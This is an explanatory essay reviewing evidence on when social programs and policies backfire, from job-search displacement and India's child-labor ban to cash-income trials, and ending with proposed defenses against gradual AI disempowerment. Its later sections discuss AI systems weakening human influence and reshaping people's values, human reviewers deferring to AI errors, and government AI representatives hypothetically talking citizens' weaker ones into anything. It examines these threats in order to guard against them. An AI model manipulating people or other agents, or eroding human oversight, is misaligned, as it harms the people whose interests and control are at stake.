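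Earlier research sometimes contained warnings that a dark logic model could have used. A small 2016 trial of the mindfulness curriculum that MYRIAD tested had found no benefit and higher anxiety in several subgroups, according to *Non-Positive Experiences Encountered by Pupils During Participation in a Mindfulness-Informed School-Based Intervention*. Studies going back to 1985 had linked group care in early childhood to more aggression at school, and Durkin and colleagues concede that the disciplinary problems in Tennessee "should not have been so unexpected." The fall in test scores there was a surprise, though, because previous research had mostly pointed the other way.

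Such warnings are easy to find after a program has failed, so a fair test would also count the programs that had the same warning signs and did no harm. Weiss and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of that test for deviancy training. Of the treatments that included a peer group, 8% had negative effects, compared with 12% of the others, so predicting harm wherever there was a peer group would have done worse than chance.

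Even a much better warning sign would mostly flag programs that do no serious harm, because serious harm is uncommon. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 programs do serious harm, and that experts flag 40 of them but also 30% of the other 950. Of the 325 programs flagged, only about one in eight would do serious harm. The flags would help researchers decide which trials need extra measurements, but they would be a poor reason to cancel all 325 programs.

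Nobody seems to have tested whether experts can do even that well. A simple test would be to ask experts, before a set of trials reported results, to estimate the chance that each program would worsen its target outcome and to name the mechanism. Researchers could then compare the forecasts with the results, and with a guess based only on how often similar programs had done harm.

A program's own early results may not give much warning either. Children in Tennessee's program were ahead at first, pupils who took The Guide became more willing to seek help, and the Adolescent Transitions Program reduced hostile exchanges between parents and teenagers. An evaluator who looked only at those measures would have recommended all three programs.

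## Do laws and whole policies backfire more often than small programs?

Nobody seems to have counted how often laws and national policies worsen the outcome that lawmakers wanted to improve, so we don't know whether they backfire more often than small programs. The closest thing to a count covers American spending and tax policies, and it shows no sign that they do harm more often. But it leaves out bans and rules for employers, which include some of the best-known apparent backfires. Large policies can also change prices, wages and competition for jobs, for better or worse, in ways that ordinary trials can't detect.

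### What an ordinary trial misses

Forrester's claim was about how a whole system responds, including its employers, families and markets, but most of the studies behind the earlier counts of harm compare people in a program with people in the same system who aren't in it. This comparison won't show a response that affects both groups equally, and it will make the program look better than it is if the program harms the comparison group.

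Suppose a town has 100 vacancies and 200 job seekers, and half of the job seekers get coaching. The coached group fills 60 of the vacancies and the others fill 40. In a trial, coaching would appear to raise employment by 20 percentage points, even though the same 100 jobs would have been filled without it.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) tested for this effect in France. The program gave young graduates who had been out of work for about six months or more a personal adviser at a private agency. The agency earned three quarters of its maximum fee only if the client found a job with a contract of at least six months and kept working.

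The researchers held two lotteries. The first set the share of eligible job seekers in each of 235 local job markets who would be offered help: none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of them. The second chose which job seekers got the offers. The markets with no offers show what would have happened without the program. Job seekers who got no offer in the other markets should do just as well as those in the markets with no offers, unless the program hurt them.

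The table covers about 11,800 people who did not report having a job at the start.

| Comparison after eight months | Difference in the share with a stable job |
|---|---|
| People with an offer vs. people without one in the same areas | +2.5 points |
| People without an offer in program areas vs. people in areas with no program | −2.1 points |
| People with an offer vs. people in areas with no program | +0.4 points |

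Most of the difference in the first comparison came from the losses of people who got no offer, and the 0.4-point gain in the last row is not significant. An ordinary trial would include only the first comparison, so the program would look like a modest success.

The results look worse when calculated from the people who used the program. For every 1,000 participants, 36 more had long-term jobs after eight months because of the program. But among the roughly 2,300 eligible job seekers in the same areas who did not take part, 48 fewer had such jobs because of it. The net loss was 12 jobs, though the margin of error includes zero. An ordinary trial would have shown a gain of 57 jobs. The participants' advantage also disappeared within a year, so at best the program helped them find work a few months sooner.

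The evidence of displacement is not strong. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and it did not clearly grow as the share of graduates offered the program rose, as it should if they were taking other people's jobs. Crépon and colleagues note that eligible graduates were only 19% of young job seekers, so even a large change in the share offered the program made little difference to competition for jobs. They also found displacement among men but not women, which they had not expected and could not explain. But they had no data on job seekers who did not qualify for the program. If some of those people lost out too, the total harm was larger.

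Whether one person's new job takes a job from someone else depends on how employers respond. In standard economic models, employers who can fill posts faster open more of them, so nobody loses out. The French study used a model in which each extra worker adds less to output than the last, because a firm can't quickly add managers or machines. Employers then create some new jobs but not enough, and the shortfall is worst in a slump, when a lack of jobs limits employment more than a lack of good applicants does. The results fit this model fairly well. In depressed areas after the 2008 recession began, eligible people who did not take part were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job, while elsewhere the loss was not statistically significant.

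A newer Swedish experiment also randomized in two steps. In *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2025) found that the assistance reduced unemployment among people who got it, mainly because caseworkers referred them to suitable vacancies earlier. They also found substantially higher unemployment among people who did not get it, and displacement was again greater in weak labor markets. However, Crépon's team cites an evaluation of Britain's New Deal for young unemployed people that found no significant effect on young people outside the program.

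Some of the job programs counted earlier as successes may therefore have helped less than they appear to. This is probably most likely for programs that only help people search for work. Training in a scarce skill, by contrast, could let an employer fill a job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

### When the wider effects are good

Wider effects can also help people outside a program. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied the charity GiveDirectly, which gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural western Kenya. One lottery decided whether a third or two thirds of the villages in each local area would take part, and a second chose the villages. In those villages, every household with a thatched roof qualified, about one in three. At the program's peak, a year's payments equaled roughly 16% of the treated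 areas' annual output.

The payments in Kenya raised average prices by only 0.1%. A larger increase could have left households that received nothing poorer, and transfers did affect local prices in Mexico. Eighteen months after the Kenyan payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they would have otherwise, about the same gain as the recipients had at that point. Each dollar given added about $2.50 to the local economy.

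Egger and colleagues tracked much of the money. Recipients spent it at local businesses, which paid more in wages, and the workers then spent more too. The businesses did not invest noticeably more, and the researchers suggest, more tentatively, that many had spare capacity. The average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour, so the owner could serve several more without hiring anyone.

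Here, an ordinary trial would have led to the opposite mistake from the one in France. If a lottery had divided households within the same village, both groups would probably have gained, and the evaluators might have concluded that the cash did little.

The results may not carry over to a national program. The money came from donors outside the area, while a government would usually have to raise taxes or borrow. A country whose shops and workers are already busy might also see higher prices instead of more output. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, cofounded GiveDirectly, although the team filed several of its analysis plans in advance.

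### Three policies that may have backfired

India's 1986 law against child labor is the clearest backfire of the three, because it seems to have increased child labor. The law banned employing children under 14 in certain occupations. Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2020), in *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation*, used national employment surveys from before and after the ban. They compared children of the same age whose siblings were either young enough to be covered by the ban or too old, to separate the ban's effect from everything else that changed in India.

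Relative to other children, those in the affected families became more likely to work and less likely to be in school. Children's wages also fell compared with adults' wages. The researchers' explanation is that the poorest families send children to work because they can't otherwise afford enough to live on, so if a ban lowers children's wages, their children have to work more to bring in the same income. The affected households also ate less, spent less and owned less after the ban.

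This method compares changes in families affected by the ban with changes in other families, so it does not directly measure the total number of working children in India. It also assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the ban, which nobody can fully check.

In August 2010, the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid that many Americans misused, replaced it with a version that was harder to crush and inject. This was a change to a product and not a law, but economists study it as a drug policy because it suddenly cut the supply of a drug that people could abuse. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. OxyContin misuse fell most where it had been common, as intended, but heroin deaths also rose most there. The Daily Beast's *Safer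 OxyContin Caused Thousands of Heroin Deaths, Researchers Find* reports that the study attributed up to 80% of a threefold rise in heroin deaths to the change.

Evans, Lieber and Power also used the timing in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. They found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and that heroin deaths began climbing the next month. Heroin deaths rose more in places where heroin and opioids had been easier to get.

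Whether the new version of OxyContin backfired depends on which outcome is counted. It reduced misuse of OxyContin, which was its immediate purpose, but both studies suggest that it mostly failed to save lives at first. Evans and colleagues found no fall in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids, and Alpert and colleagues found little sign of one. By that measure, the policy would count as having no net effect, even though many people died from a different drug than they otherwise would have.

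The results look worse over a longer period. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* reports that states with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and even cocaine. Its explanation is that the new customers helped illegal drug markets grow. If that is right, the reformulation did backfire. But over a longer period, more of the result could be due to other differences between the states, including how early fentanyl reached them.

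Researchers mostly agree that users switched drugs. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin reformulation*, accept the shift to heroin and add that some users moved to another legal opioid. Researchers still disagree about the long-run effects. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new version might still do some good by discouraging people from starting to misuse the drug. Comparing existing users' deaths in the first few years would miss that benefit.

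The evidence that "ban the box" laws backfired is weaker. These American laws delay the point at which an employer can ask about a criminal record, to give applicants with a record a chance to make their case. In *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, Doleac and Hansen used differences in when cities, counties and states adopted the laws to estimate their effects. They found that the laws reduced employment by 3.4 percentage points among young Black men without a college degree and by 2.3 points among similar Hispanic men. They suggest that some employers who can't see an applicant's record guess from race, age and education instead, and so avoid interviewing whole groups. Econofact, an economics website, reports that employers also became less likely to hire Black applicants after laws stopped them from checking credit histories.

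A 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, found errors in how Doleac and Hansen recorded some of the laws. After the correction, one of the two national surveys they used still showed about the same harm, but the other no longer showed a significant effect. The two surveys should give similar results, and the gap between them was too large to be chance, so the size of the harm, and perhaps its existence, is now in doubt.

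Even if the original finding is right, it may describe a side effect. Lawmakers mainly wanted to help people with criminal records, but the estimates cover all young men in a group, most of whom may have no record. Studies of people with records have conflicting results on whether the laws helped them.

### Why famous cases don't give a rate

Like the famous failures in crime prevention, these three cases can't show how common backfires are, because economists wrote about them for their surprising results. If 2% of 1,000 laws backfired badly, there would be 20 such cases, enough to fill a book and persuade its readers that laws usually backfire.

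The cases also had to be ones where researchers could compare people the policy affected with people it affected later, less or not at all. States adopted "ban the box" at different times, the new OxyContin affected some states more than others, and India's ban covered some children but not their older siblings. When a law applies to everyone from the same day, researchers have no good comparison, so they will miss both its harms and its benefits. To estimate how often policies backfire, researchers would need a sample of policies that wasn't selected for their results.

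### A sample of American policies

*A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2020) has the best available sample, which covers 133 changes to American spending and taxes over about fifty years. For each change, the paper divides the estimated dollar value to recipients by the net cost to the government.

Suppose a training program costs $100 per person and each graduate later pays $40 more in taxes, so the net cost is $60. If the training is worth $90 to each person, the ratio of benefit to net cost is 1.5. Giving someone a dollar has a ratio of 1 if it doesn't change how much anyone works. If the extra taxes cover a program's whole cost, the ratio is infinite.

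The main table covers 106 of the 133 policies. A negative value means that, by the best estimate, the policy made its recipients worse off.

| Type of policy | Policies | Negative value to recipients | Average value per dollar of net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preschools and schools | 10 | 1 | Paid for itself |
| College aid for young people | 22 | 1 | Paid for itself |
| College aid and tax breaks for adults | 18 | 5 | Too uncertain to tell |
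| Job training | 10 | 1 | $0.44 |
| Children's health insurance | 4 | 0 | Paid for itself |
| Adults' health insurance | 6 | 0 | $0.89 |
| Unemployment insurance | 10 | 0 | $0.61 |
| Disability insurance and disability benefits for the poor | 6 | 0 | $0.85 and $0.75 |
| Housing and food | 8 | 0 | $0.77 for housing vouchers |
| Cash and tax credits | 7 | 1 | $0.74 |
| Tax changes for top earners | 5 | 0 | $3.03 |
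| All | 106 | 9 (8%) | |

None of the nine negative values is statistically significant. Five come from tax breaks for college costs, whose estimates are extremely rough. For one of these tax breaks, the 95% interval for each dollar spent runs from a loss of $266 to a gain of $10. A sixth comes from the youth half of the JTPA training program, which Congress cut after its trial. It cost participants an estimated 21 cents per dollar spent, but the interval runs from a loss of $1.70 to a gain of $1.29.

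By contrast, 17 of the 106 policies paid for themselves according to the best estimate, and five of those did so at every value in the interval. Four large expansions of children's health insurance eventually returned an average of $1.78 for each dollar the government initially spent, because the children grew up to earn more, pay more tax and need less public support. Equalizing school funding between richer and poorer districts also paid for itself.

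These policies are evidence against the second half of Forrester's claim, that people who find a sensitive point usually push it the wrong way. Insuring poor children is an intuitive idea, and it had large effects in the intended direction.

### Why a negative value is not the same as a backfire

The 8% probably understates how often policies harmed their recipients, and it does not measure how often policies backfired. For about a fifth of the policies, including disability insurance and tax cuts for top earners, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser assumed that a dollar of benefit was worth a dollar to the person who got it. Under that assumption, those policies could not have a negative value, regardless of their actual effects.

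The 60 education and training policies give a better picture, because their values depend more on measured effects such as later earnings. Of these, 23 had significantly positive values and eight had negative values, none of them significantly so. The share with significant benefits, 38%, is close to the 36% in Welsh and Rocque's count of crime prevention. But the comparison is rough, partly because a scholarship is worth something to a student even if it has no effect on later earnings.

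A policy can also do badly on this measure without harming anyone it was supposed to help. In the table of 106 policies, 45 have a ratio below 1, meaning recipients valued the policy at less than it cost. For example, a dollar of unemployment benefits is worth about $1.20 to recipients, since it arrives when they need it most, but it costs the government about $1.95, mainly because some people stay out of work longer. The longer unemployment is a side effect, and the program still serves its main purpose of supporting people who have lost their jobs.

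The measure could also miss a backfire. A policy meant to get people into work could leave fewer of them employed and still have a positive value if it paid them well enough.

In some cases, researchers can't tell whether recipients gained or lost. The main table leaves out 27 of the original 133 policies, all of them large trials of welfare reform from the 1980s and 1990s, which together involved more than 100,000 families. These reforms offered help with finding a job but cut payments to people who broke the rules. The trials measured employment and government costs in detail, but not whether families would have paid to be in the program or to stay out of it.

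Like ordinary trials, many of the estimates also leave out any jobs that recipients took from other people. The sample covers only policies that someone had already studied well enough to put a monetary value on their effects.

### Are bans more likely to backfire than spending?

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's sample covers social insurance, education, taxes and benefits. It includes no bans and no rules about whom employers may hire, so it can't show how often policies like India's child-labor law backfire.

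Bans may be riskier, because they take away an option without removing people's reasons for wanting it. Poor Indian families still needed the income, people addicted to OxyContin still wanted an opioid, and some employers still wanted to avoid hiring people with criminal records. Each group turned to a substitute, sometimes a worse one. Drug researchers call this the "balloon" effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. Giving people money or insurance is less likely to cause such substitution, because it makes the original need less pressing.

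A small pilot would not have revealed most of these reactions. If officials had tried India's ban in one factory, children's wages would hardly have changed, and the children could have found similar work nearby. The fall in wages that seems to have pushed more children into work could happen only when the ban covered a large part of the job market. But scale can also help, as it did for the Kenyan shopkeepers, who gained customers only because so many households around them received money.

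The idea that bans are especially risky comes from famous cases, so we can't test it with those cases. Many bans may have worked without attracting much research. Even Bharadwaj and colleagues, in a summary of their Indian study, wrote that legal interventions have "undoubtedly been effective in many situations". They gave bans on child marriage, school segregation and discriminatory hiring as prime examples of laws meant to improve people's lives. For a fair count, researchers would take every ban of a certain kind that states adopted at different times, choose the target outcome in advance, and report all the results.

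## What happened when measures now proposed against AI disempowerment were tried?

Some proposed defenses against AI disempowerment are ordinary social policies that researchers have already tested. The best evidence is on cash payments, which left people with more to spend but did little for health, children's development or political participation. Recipients also worked slightly less. Some forms of job training have helped. Human reviewers often defer to the machine they should be checking. Citizens' assemblies seem to engage the people who attend. All of this evidence comes from economies that still needed workers, and nobody has evaluated the more radical proposals.

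### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its own institutions even if no AI system tried to seize it. In its account, economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems come to do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content.

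A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive, and if it treats them badly enough, its soldiers may refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to today's rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and depend less on their citizens. Elections could continue in such a country, but the government would face fewer consequences for ignoring voters.

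Losing influence in one area causes losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier. AI companions and AI-made entertainment could change what people want, including how much they mind losing influence.

Remedies can also move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to support citizens who can no longer earn a living. The citizens keep an income, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the policy was meant to preserve people's influence, it would have backfired in the system-wide way Forrester had in mind.

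The argument is a chain of plausible steps, not a measurement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. But mass unemployment could cause unrest or a collapse in spending that stops companies from building more AI. Raymond D's *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), a follow-up post by one of the original authors, collects other objections. Some critics think total wealth will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. Others expect people to use well-behaved AI to solve the problem.

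### What people propose

Kulveit and colleagues group their suggestions into four kinds:

- Measure the loss of influence, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.
- Limit AI's role. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenues to pay people an income or subsidize human work.
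- Strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, laws that people can understand, and AI "delegates" that argue for a person's interests.
- Do basic research on how to keep a whole society, and not just a single AI system, working for people.

They expect the limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them. They concede in their summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Raymond D likewise calls red tape "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". The post also suggests designing AI to work alongside people instead of replacing them, starting with tests of how well a person and an AI perform together.

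Proposals from 2026 are more specific but face the same difficulties. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. It recommends that governments pass the tax soon, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early might get the law passed, but a state that relied on token taxes would still have the dependence on AI that worries Kulveit's team. Norway may be a useful precedent, since it has a lot of oil and a government that still answers to voters. Raymond D lists it among the cases that someone should study.

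*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that public comment, boycotts and elections can't protect a culture from AI, because people judge changes to their culture by values the culture has shaped. If AI changes those values, nobody may feel a loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he discusses plans to let AI systems take charge and considers every alternative at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

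### Cash income

Some of the evidence on giving people cash exists partly because of concern about AI. In 2016 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that automation might make a universal income necessary and that someone should try a smaller version first. He later helped fund the OpenResearch trial, one of the largest and best so far.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which two nonprofits in Texas and Illinois gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40. A lottery chose them from 3,000 participants, and the other 2,000 got $50 a month. The $1,000 payments raised the average household's income by about 40%. Response rates were unusually high, at 96% for the final survey, and the researchers could check people's answers about work against state earnings records.

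A second trial, Baby's First Years, recruited 1,000 poor mothers from maternity wards in four American metropolitan areas. It randomly assigned 400 to receive $333 a month and the rest to receive $20 a month. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports how the children were doing at age four.

| Outcome | Trial | Difference the larger payment made | Kind of result |
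|---|---|---|---|
| Household income, including the cash | OpenResearch | Up about 72 cents per dollar given | Benefit |
| Participation in the labor market | OpenResearch | Down 4.1 percentage points | Side effect, or a backfire if the aim is to keep people in work |
| Quality of jobs | OpenResearch | None, with even small gains ruled out | Null |
| Stress and access to food | OpenResearch | Large improvements that soon faded | Temporary benefit |
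| Spending on children's items | OpenResearch | Up 12.6% | Benefit |
| Children's difficulties and stress, as parents reported them | OpenResearch | More | Possible harm |
| Seven measures of child development | Baby's First Years | None significant | Null |
| Political participation | OpenResearch | None detected | Null |

The OpenResearch payments worked as a replacement for lost wages. Recipients and their partners each worked one or two hours a week less, which cost the household about 28 cents for every dollar it received, but it kept the rest. The hoped-for indirect benefits mostly did not appear. Recipients without work stayed out longer, for 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8, but the jobs they found were no better. Some economists had expected a financial cushion to let people hold out for better jobs. Recipients spent most of the extra free time on leisure.

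The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, interprets the same trial more favorably. Its *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* reports that participants in their twenties worked just under two hours less per week and spent most of that time on education, while the trial detected no effect on employment among people aged 30 to 40. Vivalt's team also estimated larger effects on education among younger participants, but found no significant increase in degrees. The difference by age is plausible, but it rests on subgroup results.

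Smaller guaranteed-income pilots seem to show better effects on employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a paper from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, identifies 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. Only 30 were randomized trials with published results on employment. On average, the cash raised employment by 0.8 percentage points in those 30, but lowered it by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients.

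The larger trials are more believable. Half of the 30 pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, and the average pilot lost track of 37% of its participants. In a pilot that size with that many dropouts, chance alone would typically move the employment result by about 7 points in either direction. The actual results had a standard deviation of 8.4 points, so noise probably explains much of the variation between pilots. The average result, a rise of 0.8 points, is compatible with anything from a 2-point fall to a 4-point rise. Corinth and Mayhew advise caution even about the best pilots, which took place during or soon after the pandemic.

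The advocacy group Economic Security Project reached the opposite conclusion from much of the same material. Its *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) says that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment", based on more than 40 pilots. The report mixes randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programs, but many people were returning to work after the pandemic anyway. The University of Chicago Urban Labs relied on just three trials in its review for Cook County, Illinois, and warned that advocates often highlight the more exciting findings.

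Those three were OpenResearch, Baby's First Years and the Compton Pledge, which paid Californians about $450 a month for two years. Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients in Compton also earned moderately less and, more surprisingly, spent less. Baby's First Years had no detectable effect on mothers' employment. The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) found no sign after two years that the program affected older participants differently from working-age ones.

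*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenResearch recipients used hospitals and emergency departments more and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. More of them also reported disabilities that limited their work. The money may have made them less healthy, or it may have let them afford to see a doctor who diagnosed an existing problem.

The same ambiguity affects the results for children. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients supervised their children slightly more closely and reported more stress and behavioral problems in them. The parents may simply have noticed more. School records, which don't depend on what parents notice, showed no consistent effect. Recipients' children in Illinois had worse grades, but the difference was not statistically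 significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

Baby's First Years was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.20 standard deviations, so a large benefit at age four is unlikely. It would probably have missed a gain of 0.06, the average for school programs in large trials. Early, preliminary results suggested that the money had changed infants' brain activity, but the trial did not find this effect at age four. Benefits might still emerge later. Krause and colleagues cite studies without random assignment in which children whose families received extra income, from a casino or a larger tax refund, went on to have better education and earnings.

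The political results matter most for disempowerment, because an income should help people defend their interests if poverty is what keeps them out of politics. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* found no effect on political participation or engagement in the OpenResearch trial. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the gap in turnout between richer and poorer Americans. The next generation may respond differently. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* found that unconditional payments to households made some children more likely to vote as adults, depending on the family's social and economic background.

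All of these trials differ importantly from the proposed use. They gave extra money for a few years to a small number of people who could still look for work, and in the OpenResearch trial the money came from nonprofits. A response to AI might be a permanent state income that replaces most people's wages. A small fall in work would then hardly matter if there were few jobs to leave. Kulveit's team describes the danger that a government which pays its citizens will stop listening to them, and no cash trial has tested for that.

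### Retraining

Retraining can help displaced workers only if they can move to jobs that AI doesn't do. Its record is mixed. A new program under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 replaced JTPA, the federal program whose trial found gains for adults and possible harm to some young people. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, tested the new program in 28 areas. One-to-one help from staff raised earnings, but access to money for training produced no further gain within 30 months. Many people without that money found training elsewhere, so the result is stronger evidence about the funding than about training itself.

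Trade Adjustment Assistance is a closer parallel, because it offers training and income support to Americans who lose their jobs to foreign competition. A matched comparison by Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) suggested that it backfired, since participants earned about $3,300 a year less than similar unemployed workers four years later. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) used a better comparison, based on the fact that some applications happened to go to lenient government investigators and others to strict ones, so approval depended partly on chance. Workers who were approved because of a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. The apparent harm in the earlier study may therefore have come from matching participants with workers who differed from them in ways the study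 didn't measure.

The best results come from programs that train people for a particular industry with unfilled jobs, such as Per Scholas in information technology. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomized trials of four such programs and found earnings gains of just over a tenth to about a third. These programs screen applicants for skills and motivation, so they turn many people away and might do less for the average displaced worker. Some graduates may also take jobs that others would have had. AI could next automate an industry that is short of workers today, so this evidence is useful for a slow transition but not for an economy with little human work left.

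### Human review of automated decisions

Laws that require a person to approve an AI's decisions will protect human influence only if the reviewer notices and corrects its mistakes. Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 decisions wrong. A reviewer who fixes five of those but overturns eight correct ones leaves 13 wrong, so the review has backfired.

In experiments, people overseeing AI have both deferred to its mistakes and made results worse by intervening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

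*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was the stronger of the two, while the combination tended to help when the person was stronger. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since come to outperform people at many more tasks, so adding a human reviewer may now reduce accuracy more often.

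There is less evidence from real work, but it includes one encouraging case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse see a computer's risk score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. They had their own information about each family, whereas the radiologists had only the image.

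A society might accept a few more errors to keep people in charge of prison sentences or military force, but a reviewer who approves nearly everything doesn't provide that control either. The proposed use is also harder than the tests, because reviewers would have to judge decisions too complex for them to follow. Kulveit and colleagues note that reviewers might then need more AI to help.

### Citizens' assemblies

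A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen members of the public to hear evidence, debate it and make recommendations. It is the best-known attempt at the more representative democracy that Kulveit's team wants.

Deliberation seems to have good effects on participants. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other issues at an event called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) found that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, compared with a control group that stayed at home. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) reported differences in political engagement and actual voting a year later. That is notable for one weekend, given that three years of cash had no detectable effect on participation.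 But people willing to give up a weekend for politics may be unusually open to deliberation.

Effects on policy are much less certain. Ireland legalized same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018 by referendum, after assemblies had recommended both changes. But public opinion was already shifting, so voters might have approved the changes without the assemblies. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens proposed a new voting system in 2004. The proposal won 58% of the vote in a 2005 referendum, just short of the 60% it needed, and lost heavily in a second one in 2009. Such cases show that governments sometimes act on assemblies' recommendations, but they don't measure the assemblies' net effect on policy. There is also no clear sign of backfire.

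Assemblies also depend on a government that is willing to listen, and disempowerment would undermine that willingness. If AI had already changed what people value, an assembly would faithfully report the changed values. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar doubt about direct democracy, since giving voters more power also gives more power to whatever shapes their opinions.

### Proposals with no evaluated precedent

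No one has evaluated a precedent for international limits on AI development, new forms of ownership for AI companies, bans on AI systems owning property, taxes on tokens, or AI delegates. These measures could still work, but the rates of success and harm from ordinary social programs are a poor guide to their effects.

Ownership has a partial parallel in the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests some of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Krause and colleagues cite research linking the payments to fewer child deaths and fewer referrals to child protection services. But those studies test the effect of receiving money, not whether owning a share of an industry gives people any control over it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that ownership may not give people control, based on the example of England's landed aristocrats, who owned a great deal when the industrial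 revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

AI delegates could be unequally matched. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* describes a scenario in which a citizen with a weak AI representative faces a government that runs tens of thousands of much better ones. The government's systems could probably talk the citizen's representative into anything. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by having stronger and weaker models negotiate for people whose interests are known in advance.

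International limits are the hardest to test, because a limit that covers the whole world leaves no comparison group. The other proposals may also depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries restrain AI, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence.

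## How much caution does a risk of backfire justify?

The most far-reaching proposals against disempowerment have no track record, so people must decide on them without good estimates of the risk of harm. For an ordinary program, a modest risk of backfire is a good reason to test it and be able to stop it, but a poor reason to reject it. The case for holding back is much stronger if the harm would be permanent or far larger than the benefit, and weaker if waiting makes the problem harder to solve. People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about which of these conditions holds.

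### Ten years of an invented program

This formula gives a program's expected value, or average result:

Expected value = (chance of benefit × size of benefit) − (chance of harm × size of harm) − cost

Suppose that 20% of the programs a government might adopt do 1 unit of good a year, 70% do nothing and 10% do 1 unit of harm a year. Each costs 0.2 units a year to run. Over ten years, the average program does 2.0 units of good and 1.0 of harm, and costs 2.0. Its expected value is therefore −1.0, and a government would do better to adopt none of the programs than all of them.

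Useless programs contribute more to the average loss than backfires do. They lose 1.4 units (70% of 2.0), while the harmful programs do 1.0 unit of damage. Even if the harmful tenth did nothing instead, the average result would only rise to zero.

Now suppose a perfect evaluation after one year lets the government end every program except the good ones. The average program loses 0.1 in the first year. The good fifth then gains 0.8 a year after costs for nine years, which adds 1.44 when averaged over all programs, so the total is about +1.3. Even if the evaluation cost as much as running the program for six years, trying the program would still be better than doing nothing.

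A more cautious approach is a pilot, in which the government runs each program at a tenth of its full size for a year, then adopts only the good ones. The table compares the three approaches under different assumptions, with doing nothing always scored as zero.

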